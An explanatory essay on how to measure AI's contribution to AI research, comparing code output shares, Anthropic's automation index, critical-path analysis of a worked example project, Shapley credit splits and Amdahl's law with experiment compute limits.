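# Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research: critical paths, researcher equivalents and time saved

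## What output shares count, and what they leave out

AI research is the work of developing AI systems, from choosing ideas to running experiments and training models. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. Since 2025, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given a growing part of the work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, run it, read the errors and try again. Newer versions do this for hours at a time.

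Governments, outside researchers and AI companies want to know how much AI's contribution to AI research matters. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI, more capable systems may arrive sooner than past trends suggest, and people may have less time to test them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the company has not reached that point but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

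Most of the indicators that companies have published so far are output shares, meaning the fraction of some countable output, such as lines of code or completed tasks, that AI produced. Output shares are easy to collect because engineers' software already keeps most of the records. But they don't directly measure how much sooner the research finishes or how much better the resulting models are, which is what people usually want to know.

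### The steps of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the job of an AI researcher into over sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists was too coarse to be useful. Its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything these scientists do.

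Epoch AI's tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* lists them as deciding on priorities, designing experiments, building code, running training jobs, analysing results and communicating findings. Each category covers quite different kinds of work. "Running", for instance, includes watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong, keeping a large cluster of processors working, and keeping finished models available to users.

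AI's ability varies widely from step to step. When OpenAI broke down its agents' results by type of task, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments because one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate copy of Claude, the company's family of models, was given the outcome of each session and judged the answers. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

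### A small project in numbers

To see how these quantities differ, suppose a small team wants to find out whether a change to its training method makes a model better. Somebody designs the experiment. Then one person writes the code while another builds an evaluation set, the questions that will test the model. The experiment runs unattended on the cluster for five days. Afterwards, the team analyses the results, decides whether to adopt the change and writes up the experiment.

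| Task | Can start after | Days without AI | Days with AI | Who works, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the experiment | – | 3 | 3 | Human 3 days |
| B. Write the code | A | 6 | 1 | AI ½ day, human ½ day |
| C. Build the evaluation set | A | 4 | 2 | AI 1 day, human 1 day |
| D. Run on the cluster | B and C | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| E. Analyse the results | D | 2 | 1 | AI ½ day, human ½ day |
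| F. Decide and write up | E | 2 | 2 | Human 2 days |

One person works on each task that needs labour. In the version with AI, AI writes 90% of the lines of code, so the project's output share is 90%.

Labour time is the total human work that goes into the project, whether people do it side by side or one after another. AI reduces it from 17 person-days to 7, or by 59%.

Elapsed time is the number of calendar days from start to finish. Without AI, the project takes 3 + 6 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18 days. The four days spent on the evaluation set don't add to the total because that work happens during the coding. With AI, the project takes 3 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13 days. AI wrote nine out of ten lines of code and shortened the project by 28%.

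The fourth quantity is progress, meaning how much better the resulting models are, and nothing in the table bears on it. The new training method may be a large improvement or a waste of five days on the cluster, and the other three numbers would be the same either way. (The vocabulary is a trap here. OpenAI's November report divides research into inputs, process and outputs, and by outputs it means improvements in what models can do. Those are progress in the sense used here, and a line of code is not one of them.)

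Agent hours are easily mistaken for human labour time. Free Press Journal reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, drawing on a report about Anthropic's own workforce, said that by August the agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. The same report found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer them. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, agents are active for about 1.2 hours per human hour. Even active hours don't measure how much human work the agents replaced, because an agent may do a person's day of work in ten minutes, or spend a day on something a person would soon have dropped.

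AI agents can also produce a lot of output while making little progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. These early results involve a single technique, so they are thin evidence about AI research as a whole, but they are decent evidence that an agent can run many experiments and achieve little.

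### The published code shares

The best-documented share of code written by AI is Anthropic's. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a higher figure of 90% or more. A footnote explains that this figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic reasonably calls the 80% conservative, because its tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software, not people, generated. But as a measure of AI research, the 80% leaves out the scripts and experimental code that make up a good deal of research and that nobody ever merges.

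Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generates 50% of new code at its subsidiary Google. "New code" and "lines merged to production" are different denominators, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the companies.

A second kind of figure counts code per person. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same document gives the same eightfold rise but measures it against 2021 to 2025. That is a bigger claim, because output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. Anthropic's detailed discussion supports the comparison with 2024. A later figure counts commits, the separate bundles of changes that engineers save. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* puts commits per engineer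 at about five times their level six months earlier.

The code is real, and a rise of this size is hard to explain without AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and its staff, when polled, guessed about fourfold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to internal data, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Others can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The code figure is measured against 2024 and the pace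 of development against one year earlier, but even allowing for that, eightfold and twofold are too far apart for the first to serve as a rough estimate of the second.

### Why lines and tasks make poor weights

An output share doesn't show whether AI replaced a team's work or added to it, regardless of the code's quality. For example, a team used to write 100 lines of code a day. If AI now writes 80 of the 100 and the team writes 20, AI's share is 80%. If the team still writes 100 and AI adds 400 more, AI's share is also 80%. In the first case, AI has freed most of the team's coding time and total output is unchanged. In the second, it has freed none of that time, and its contribution depends on whether the extra 400 lines were worth having.

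Anthropic's two figures don't fit either case well. If total output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and Claude wrote at least 80% of it, the remainder could be as large as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Yet Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code rather than typing it. Gaps in the tracing and machine-generated files may explain the difference, in which case Claude's true share is higher than 80%. Alternatively, the typical engineer may differ from the company average. Much of the new code clearly came on top of the old volume, and some of it is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up.

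Line counts give every line the same weight, though lines vary enormously in their value to a research project. In one of Anthropic's own examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the single debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A fix of that kind may change one line, so it counts for less than a page of boilerplate. Line counts can therefore understate AI's contribution as well as inflate it. They also leave out every step that produces no code. In the example project, those steps include three days of design at the start and two days of decision and writing at the end, all done by humans.

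Counting tasks can include any kind of work, which seems fairer, but the share depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. In the example project, AI takes part in three of six tasks, or 50%. If the team's planning software records the same coding work as ten tasks instead of one, the project has fifteen tasks and AI takes part in twelve, or 80%.

Epoch AI faced the same decision when it drew up its list. It split a task when its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also divided work that needs research judgement more finely, because people disagree about whether AI can do it. The list is therefore good for seeing which parts of the job AI has reached. It would be an odd set of weights, though, because the number of entries for an activity reflects how Epoch AI expects automation to proceed there. That number has no fixed relation to how many hours researchers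 spend on the activity or how much depends on it, and Epoch AI doesn't claim otherwise.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, goes beyond measuring code. It proposes that companies report how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. For the first of these, Anthropic built the R&D Automation Index, which it describes as a prototype. The company went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and used Claude to rate the tasks on a scale that Epoch AI had published three months before.

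| Level | Name | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | None |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional convenience, such as a look-up or a polished paragraph |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction; a person decides and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
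| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely and makes the decisions.

The index improves on a count of lines of code because it includes work that produces no code and distinguishes an agent that fills in a function from one that carries out a whole task. The scale grades who does the work and how closely a person supervises. Only the AL2 definition mentions speed, and only in passing. A task can reach AL4 and still take as long as before, for example because the agent waits four days for a cluster. The index therefore can't support Ghaffary's claim, in *Anthropic says Claude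 drives over 25% of its research and development*, that the result is the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much the work changed, because the share moves when tasks cross the AL4 cut-off. If many tasks sat just below AL4 in February and AI took over a little more of each, a modest change in the work could make the share rise sharply. Conversely, if AI became much faster at tasks it already leads, the index would not change.

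A percentage of "work" also requires weighting the tasks, and the choice of weights can matter more than the ratings. A rater might put the coding task in the example project at AL3, because a person spends as much time on it as the AI does, or at AL4, if the person's half-day consists of supervising and approving. At AL3, AI leads 0% of the project, even though it wrote 90% of the code. At AL4, it leads 17% if every task counts equally, 35% if tasks are weighted by the labour they took before AI, and 11% if they are weighted by the working time they take now, human and AI together. The last weighting has the perverse effect that a task counts for less as AI gets faster at it.

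The source material adds another bias of unknown size, because Slack messages and documents record only what people wrote down. An afternoon spent thinking about which idea to drop may leave one sentence or nothing, while an agent's work leaves a full log. Anthropic acknowledges some of the difficulties. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two of them, the lack of a standard method across companies and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work. Epoch AI called its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, and if the method and rater stayed fixed, some of these errors would largely cancel between editions. But the rater is harder to keep fixed if it improves with each new model.

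Even a perfect rating, with weights that everyone accepted, would treat each task separately. In the example project, AI cuts the coding from six days to one, but the cluster run starts only four days sooner because it also needs the evaluation set, which now takes two days. Accounting for the lost day requires knowing the project's critical path, meaning the order of the tasks and which of them hold up the rest.

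## The share of a project's critical path done by AI

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, and its length sets the earliest date on which the project can finish. Only time saved on this path can bring that date forward. AI's share of the critical path is a better measure than its share of the code in one respect, because it takes the order of the work into account. But there can be several defensible figures for AI's share, even when a project has only one critical path.

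### Finding the path

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the critical-path method after a trial at the chemical company DuPont, which wanted to know whether computers could help plan large engineering projects. The method separates planning from scheduling. The planner first lists the tasks and notes which other tasks must finish before each one can start. This gives a task graph, with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. The planner then adds durations and works out the dates in two passes.

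The forward pass starts at day 0 and finds the earliest date on which each task can start. A task that waits for several others can't begin until the last of them is finished:

*earliest start = the largest value of (earliest start + duration) among the tasks it waits for*

The backward pass starts from the project's end date and finds how late each task can finish without moving that date:

*latest finish = the smallest value of (latest finish − duration) among the tasks that wait for it*

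A task's slack, which Kelley and Walker call total float, is its latest finish time minus its earliest start time minus its duration. A task with no slack is critical, and an unbroken chain of critical tasks from the project's start to its end is a critical path.

For the small project in the previous section, in which a team tests a change to its training method, the two passes give these dates:

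| Task | Without AI: earliest start and finish | Latest finish | Slack | With AI: earliest start and finish | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the experiment | 0–3 | 3 | 0 | 0–3 | 3 | 0 |
| B. Write the code | 3–9 | 9 | 0 | 3–4 | 5 | 1 |
| C. Build the evaluation set | 3–7 | 9 | 2 | 3–5 | 5 | 0 |
| D. Run on the cluster | 9–14 | 14 | 0 | 5–10 | 10 | 0 |
| E. Analyse the results | 14–16 | 16 | 0 | 10–11 | 11 | 0 |
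| F. Decide and write up | 16–18 | 18 | 0 | 11–13 | 13 | 0 |

Without AI, the critical path is A-B-D-E-F and takes 18 days. The evaluation set could be two days late without delaying the project. With AI, the evaluation set takes longer than the coding, so the critical path becomes A-C-D-E-F and takes 13 days. Coding now has a day of slack, so a better coding agent would not make the project finish sooner.

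When Kelley and Walker presented the method, an engineer from Boeing asked whether shortening a schedule might replace one critical path with another. Walker answered that it adds critical paths, but the old one doesn't drop out entirely. This is true for a planner who pays for each day saved and stops shortening a task once another chain is equally long. But in the example, AI shortens coding by a full day beyond that point, so the experiment is held up by the evaluation set and coding is no longer on the critical path.

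How much this matters depends on how many tasks are critical. In DuPont's first full test, the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were. The planners found they could finish two months earlier than the authorised date at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1% more in direct costs, because so few jobs needed hurrying. Kelley and Walker remark that a manager without this information would probably have rushed every job. Giving every researcher a coding agent is similar, because agents speed up the tasks they are good at, whether or not those tasks are critical. In the example, five of the six tasks are critical, which makes AI look more useful than it would if most of the work had slack. The 10% figure may not hold for research projects, though.

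Human code review became the slow step at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Two figures for AI's share

One way to calculate AI's share of the critical path is to take the path as it was before AI and find the fraction of its days spent on tasks that the team later hands to AI, or the "handed-over share". Coding and analysis took 6 + 2 = 8 of the 18 days on the old path, so the handed-over share is 44%. The team also hands over the evaluation set, but that doesn't count here because it wasn't on the old path.

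The alternative is to take the project as it is now and count the time AI spends working on the critical path. AI spends one day on the evaluation set and half a day on the analysis, which is 1.5 days out of 13, or 12%. This fraction can be called the AI-time share.

Both calculations correctly describe the same project. The handed-over share measures how much of the old schedule was spent on tasks that AI now works on. It doesn't measure how well AI does them, so it would still be 44% if AI had cut coding from six days to five and a half. It also counts a whole task as AI's even when a person still does half of it.

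The AI-time share has a worse defect, because it goes down as AI gets faster. Suppose the people in the example take as long as before over their parts of each task, and only the agents' speed changes:

| Speed of the agents | Length of the project | AI's time on the path | AI-time share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 14.5 days | 3 days | 21% |
| As in the example | 13 days | 1.5 days | 12% |
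| Twice as fast | 12.25 days | 0.75 days | 6% |
| Instant | 11.5 days | 0 days | 0% |

AI helps the team most in the bottom row, where its share is zero. A rise in AI's share of critical-path time is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It could mean that AI has taken over the design of experiments, which would be a large change in how research works, or only that the agents have become slower.

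### Why the credit does not add up

The time saved can't be worked out from AI's share of either the old or the new critical path alone. It has to be found by comparing the two schedules. Here, AI saves five days, but it is again difficult to say which of its tasks those days came from.

One test removes AI from one task at a time and recalculates the end date. Another starts with no AI and adds it to one task at a time. The two tests give different results, and neither result is five.

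| Task | Days lost if AI leaves this task only | Days saved if AI joins this task only | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Write the code | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C. Build the evaluation set | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E. Analyse the results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The time AI saves on the analysis is easy to measure. No other task runs alongside it, so a day saved there always shortens the project by a day. Coding and building the evaluation set happen in parallel, and the cluster run can't start until both are done. If AI helps only with the evaluation set, the team saves nothing, because the code still takes six days. If AI helps only with the code, the team saves two days and then has to wait for the evaluation set. If AI helps with both, the team saves four days, two of which are saved only because AI works on both tasks. Measuring each task's contribution by removing AI from that task alone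 counts those two days twice, while measuring it by adding AI to that task alone leaves them out.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, splits the time saved into shares that add up to the total. The calculation adds AI to one task at a time, counts the days each addition saves, and averages the savings over every possible order. Adding AI to the coding saves two days in the half of the orders where the coding comes before the evaluation set and four days in the other half, so the coding's share is three days. Adding AI to the evaluation set saves two days if the coding already has AI and none otherwise, so its share is one day. The analysis also gets one day, because adding AI to it saves one day in every order.

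This split treats all orders as equally likely, which amounts to choosing to divide the two shared days equally. A team that used AI first for coding and only later for evaluation sets could reasonably credit two days to each. The split also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If the team's planning software lists the coding as two consecutive three-day tasks, each of which AI cuts to half a day, the total credit for coding rises from 3 days to about 3.17 and the evaluation set's falls to 0.83, even though the work is the same. The calculation also needs the length of the project for every combination of tasks with and without AI. There are eight combinations here, of which the team has observed only one or two, and a project with twenty tasks would have over a million.

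The Shapley split is unnecessary for most purposes. AI's effect on the whole project is five days, however they are divided. The split doesn't show what would happen if the team lost its coding agent, or where faster agents would help next. The column for taking AI away gives the effect of losing the coding agent as four days, and the slack column shows that faster coding agents wouldn't be the next improvement to help.

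### Loops and dead ends

Kelley and Walker assume that each task is complete before the next one starts and that the arrows only run forward. They thought their approach could be useful for applied research "directed toward a well-defined objective". Much AI research doesn't fit that description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Teams also often return to the design after the analysis.

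Loops are easier to handle after the project is over, because a second round of design can be recorded as a separate task with its own dates, so the graph no longer contains a loop. If the example team needed three rounds before it could decide, the project would take 3 × 11 + 2 = 35 days with AI and 3 × 16 + 2 = 50 days without.

But this assumes three rounds in both cases, and AI can change the number. If AI makes code faster to write, the team may add rounds to try ideas it would otherwise have dropped after a short conversation. A good suggestion from AI during the design may instead let the team skip a round. Skipping a round saves 11 days, more than twice what AI saves in the one-round project, but this saving wouldn't appear on the critical path, because the path contains only work that took place. Any share of the path, however calculated, therefore leaves out what may be AI's most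 valuable contribution.

Abandoned work raises a similar problem. If the team builds a second evaluation set and then drops it, that work is not on the critical path because nothing waited for it. But a failed experiment is on the path if the team waited for the result before making its next decision. It delayed the project just as a successful one would have, but a path traced backwards from the finished code would miss it because nothing from it survives in the final model.

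### Uncertain durations

At about the time of DuPont's tests, planners for the US Navy's Polaris missile programme developed a related system, PERT (the Program Evaluation and Review Technique). They asked the people responsible for each task for optimistic, most likely and pessimistic durations, and calculated an expected duration from these. Kelley and Walker objected that schedules based on expected durations give completion dates that are too early.

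In the example, suppose coding with AI takes half a day four times out of five, and three days the fifth time because the agent misunderstands something. The average is still one day, so the scheduled length is still 13 days. But the cluster run also has to wait two days for the evaluation set, so finishing the code in half a day saves no time, and taking three days delays the run by a day. The project therefore takes 13.2 days on average, 0.2 days longer than scheduled. This error will be larger with agents that are usually very fast but occasionally get badly stuck.

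It also means that coding is on the critical path in one project out of five. Kelley and Walker tried to define how critical a task is when durations are uncertain, but did not solve the problem. A sensible solution is to simulate the project thousands of times on a modern computer and count how often each task is critical. AI's share of the critical path is then an average over many possible paths, and its accuracy depends on the guesses about how often agents get stuck.

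### Shared people and shared clusters

The basic method assumes that people and equipment are available whenever a task is ready to start. Kelley and Walker acknowledge this, and describe one plan that required 27 mechanics when DuPont had 8. Fitting the work to 8 mechanics made the critical path about 20% longer.

In the example, coding and the evaluation set overlap because two people do them. If only one person were free, the two tasks would take ten days without AI instead of six, and the project would take 22. With AI, one person could still finish the project in 13 days if two agents did their parts first and the person then checked the code and then the evaluation set. AI would save nine days instead of five because the team has fewer people, even though the graph and the agents are the same.

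A shortage of computing power has the opposite effect. Suppose another team has booked the cluster until day 9. AI gets everything ready by day 5, but the experiment can't start until day 9, and the project ends on day 17. AI saves one day, all of it in the analysis. The critical path now begins with the other team's experiment, which wouldn't appear on a graph of this project alone.

Kelley and Walker regarded projects that share resources as a very difficult problem and left it to later research. Such sharing may well be normal in AI companies. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which AI does all the research labour and there is 900 times as much of it. The main finding was that computing power for experiments would probably limit progress. This suggests that a company should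 draw one graph for the cluster and all the projects that use it, although five interviews about a hypothetical case can't establish how long experiments queue today.

### Work that AI does under direction

Real tasks go back and forth between AI and people, so they are harder to divide into AI time and human time than the tasks in the example. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes the development of a large language model and includes 769 task records from 56 people who worked on it. AI took part in nearly all the tasks. For choices of method or parameters, AI most often made a proposal that a person then selected (55% of decisions). People made the final choice in 86% of cases.

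In 588 tasks, participants recalled a serious difficulty and how they got past it. Human help moved the work forward in 76% of these tasks, and the agents recovered by themselves in 23%. The help usually consisted of explaining something to the agent or finding out what had gone wrong, and people took over the work themselves in fewer than 1% of cases. An agent may therefore do almost all of a task but still have to wait for someone to answer it. If it gets stuck at six in the evening and a researcher replies at nine the next morning, the critical path includes fifteen hours in which neither did anything. Those hours are not human labour, but it would be odd to count them as AI time. If agents often have to wait for an answer, the way this time is classified could easily determine the measured AI share.

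The same records raise a harder problem for the handed-over share, which depends on how long each task would have taken without AI. Participants estimated this for 455 completed tasks. They said 33% would have been infeasible and another 27% would have taken more than eight hours, with no upper limit. An infeasible task has no duration to put on the old path. One could treat it as infinitely long, which makes AI's share of the path 100% and the time saved infinite, or leave it out, which drops the cases where AI may have mattered most.

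The 33% should be treated with caution because participants were asked only whether they could have done their own part of the work with the same scope, quality and resources. A colleague with other skills might have managed it, or the team might have settled for something simpler that served nearly as well. The 151 infeasible tasks all came from 27 of the 56 participants, who may have had different work from the others or a different idea of what is infeasible. To measure the effect on the critical path, it would be better to ask what the project would have done instead and how long that would have taken.

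### The records a company would need

AI companies already have some of the data. Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, so the company could log when each agent was working. The software that allocates a cluster normally records when each job joined the queue, started and stopped, but it is harder to track when people were working.

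*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for companies and governments, one of which measures how researchers spend their time. Software on researchers' computers would use AI to recognise what they are doing and sort their time into categories. Some categories would cover traditional research activities, such as writing code, designing experiments and holding meetings. Others would cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what they produce and debugging their behaviour. The company would report the average and median share of time in each category and track these figures over the years.

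They rate the proposal as moderately feasible, since somebody has to write the software and employees may object to it. They also concede that it can't detect mental effort, such as an hour spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and that the shares may shift because the company's priorities have changed. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a pilot study in which AI agents wrote exam questions, provides a small real example. Its time records are approximate and cover about 80 hours of researcher time over ten days, with 52.5% spent on building and running the pipeline and 10% on framing the research.

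Time allocation would be good evidence of how researchers' jobs are changing. In the example project, coding falls from 35% to 7% of human time, while design rises from 18% to 43%. But the metric covers only labour time, so it leaves out the five days on the cluster. The percentages would also be the same whether the team did the coding before, after or alongside the evaluation set. Two companies could therefore report the same allocation and have quite different critical paths.

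To find the path, a company would have to add three things to these records:

- the start and finish of every task, including cluster runs and work that the team later abandoned
- what each task was waiting for before it could start, and what held it up once it had, whether that was another task, a place in the queue or an answer from a person
- an estimate of how long the task would take without AI, preferably from before the work began, with room to say that the team wouldn't have attempted it

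Of these items, ordinary logs are most likely to lack the second. The internal messages behind Anthropic's automation index might yield a rough list of dependencies, since people often complain in writing about what they are waiting for. Researchers could then correct the list for a random sample of finished projects, which would take much less work than tracking every task in the company. They would still have to decide what counts as a task and what it really depended on, and a company with a reason to want a low figure could make those decisions in ways that lower it.

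Even a few dozen such projects would be useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes could hold back AI progress, and a log of what each task was waiting for would provide some. In the example project, the log would show that the cluster run took up 28% of the critical path before AI and 38% afterwards, although it lasted five days in both cases.

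## Amdahl's law and other limits on how much AI can speed up research

The cluster run takes up a larger share of the example project with AI than without it, because the work around it got shorter. Amdahl's law, which computer designers developed for the same problem in the 1960s, gives the maximum speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

### The ceiling on a speedup

Amdahl (1967), writing at IBM, argued against the fashion for building faster computers by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors couldn't share it. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share to 20%, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, or about 13%. Those shares would limit the speedup to five times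 and about seven and a half times, close to the limit of five to seven times that Amdahl gave.

The paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries Amdahl's name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. Tasks that AI speeds up account for a fraction *p* of that time, and AI makes them *s* times as fast. They now take *p/s*, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

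*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). A tenfold speedup requires AI to accelerate work that took up more than 90% of the original time.

On the example project's old critical path, AI cuts the coding and analysis from 8 of the 18 days to 2. So *p* is 44%, *s* is 4, and the law predicts a speedup of 1.5, or a 12-day project. The project actually takes 13 days, a speedup of 1.38. The team spends the extra day waiting for the evaluation set, which didn't hold up the old project and so isn't part of *p*. Amdahl's law assumes that tasks run one after another. If some run in parallel, the law gives an upper limit on the speedup, which the project may not reach.

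Labour time doesn't have this problem, because person-days add up in whatever order people work. AI cuts 12 of the 17 person-days to 2, which makes *p* 71% and *s* 6, and the formula correctly gives a 2.4-fold reduction in labour. But a forecast of when research will finish shouldn't use the labour figure, because the same project finishes only 1.38 times as fast.

If coding, evaluation and analysis took no time, including the parts that people still do, the project would still need 10 days for the design, the cluster run and the write-up. The maximum speedup is therefore 1.8 times. The team has already reached 1.38 times, so even perfect automation of those three tasks would make the project only 1.3 times as fast as it is now.

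The ceiling rises when AI starts to speed up a task that it didn't help with before. If AI cut the design from three days to a day and a half, the project would take 11.5 days, the same as if agents did their present share of the work instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research that separates these two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much of an automated task one unit of computing power can do, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. The model doesn't cover shortages of experiment compute, the computing power that researchers need for test runs.

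*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI agents. Agents take the place of processors, and the work that needs new human thinking is the part that can't be divided among them. If that part is 20% of the work, a thousand agents can't make the work more than five times as fast. The paper's simulations follow from these assumptions and don't test them, so the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how much of the work needs new human thinking.

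### When one input can stand in for another

Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic for AI research because it assumes that faster work on one part of a project does not shorten the rest. A team with plenty of labour could spend more of it on choosing experiments and so need less time on the cluster. In the example project, cutting the run from five days to two would reduce the total to 10 days, as would making coding, evaluation and analysis instantaneous.

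Economists describe this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. It measures the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. A common formula for research effort, *R*, keeps this elasticity constant:

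*R = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

*L* is labour and *C* is experiment compute, each measured relative to its starting level, and *a* is the weight on labour. If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1. With compute unchanged, so that *C* = 1, the formula becomes

*R = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/L)*

This is Amdahl's law, with *a* in the place of *p* and *L* in the place of *s*. At an elasticity of 1, the formula turns into *L^a · C^(1−a)*, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. The table gives the research effort that results from more labour when the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays fixed:

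| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Ten times | A thousand times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 8.31 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for years. At an elasticity of 0.8, it is sixteen times the starting level. The elasticity is hard to learn from modest gains because doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 to 1.46 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2 (first column), and nobody measures research effort well enough to distinguish values in that range. A thousandfold increase in labour would make the differences easy to measure, but too late to help forecast the effect of that increase.

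Confusingly, economists also associate Amdahl's law with an elasticity of 0. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, does so for a person who divides a fixed working day between tasks. If every experiment needs exactly one analysis, a person who can code experiments faster moves time from coding to analysis until the numbers of experiments and analyses match again. Output then rises by the amount Amdahl's law predicts. A fivefold speedup on a tenth of the person's time raises output by 8.7%, compared with 17.5% at an elasticity of 1 and 40% at 2.

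Researchers can shift hours from coding to analysis, but they can't turn spare hours into compute. So when compute is fixed, an elasticity of substitution of 0 gives no gain, and Amdahl's result appears at 0.5 instead of at 0. An elasticity estimated for one of these situations gives wrong answers in the other.

### The dispute over experiment compute

Whether a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back AI research depends largely on how far labour can replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Those who expect compute to be a bottleneck argue that ideas must eventually be tested in large runs, however clever the people or AI systems that had them. Others argue that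 better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

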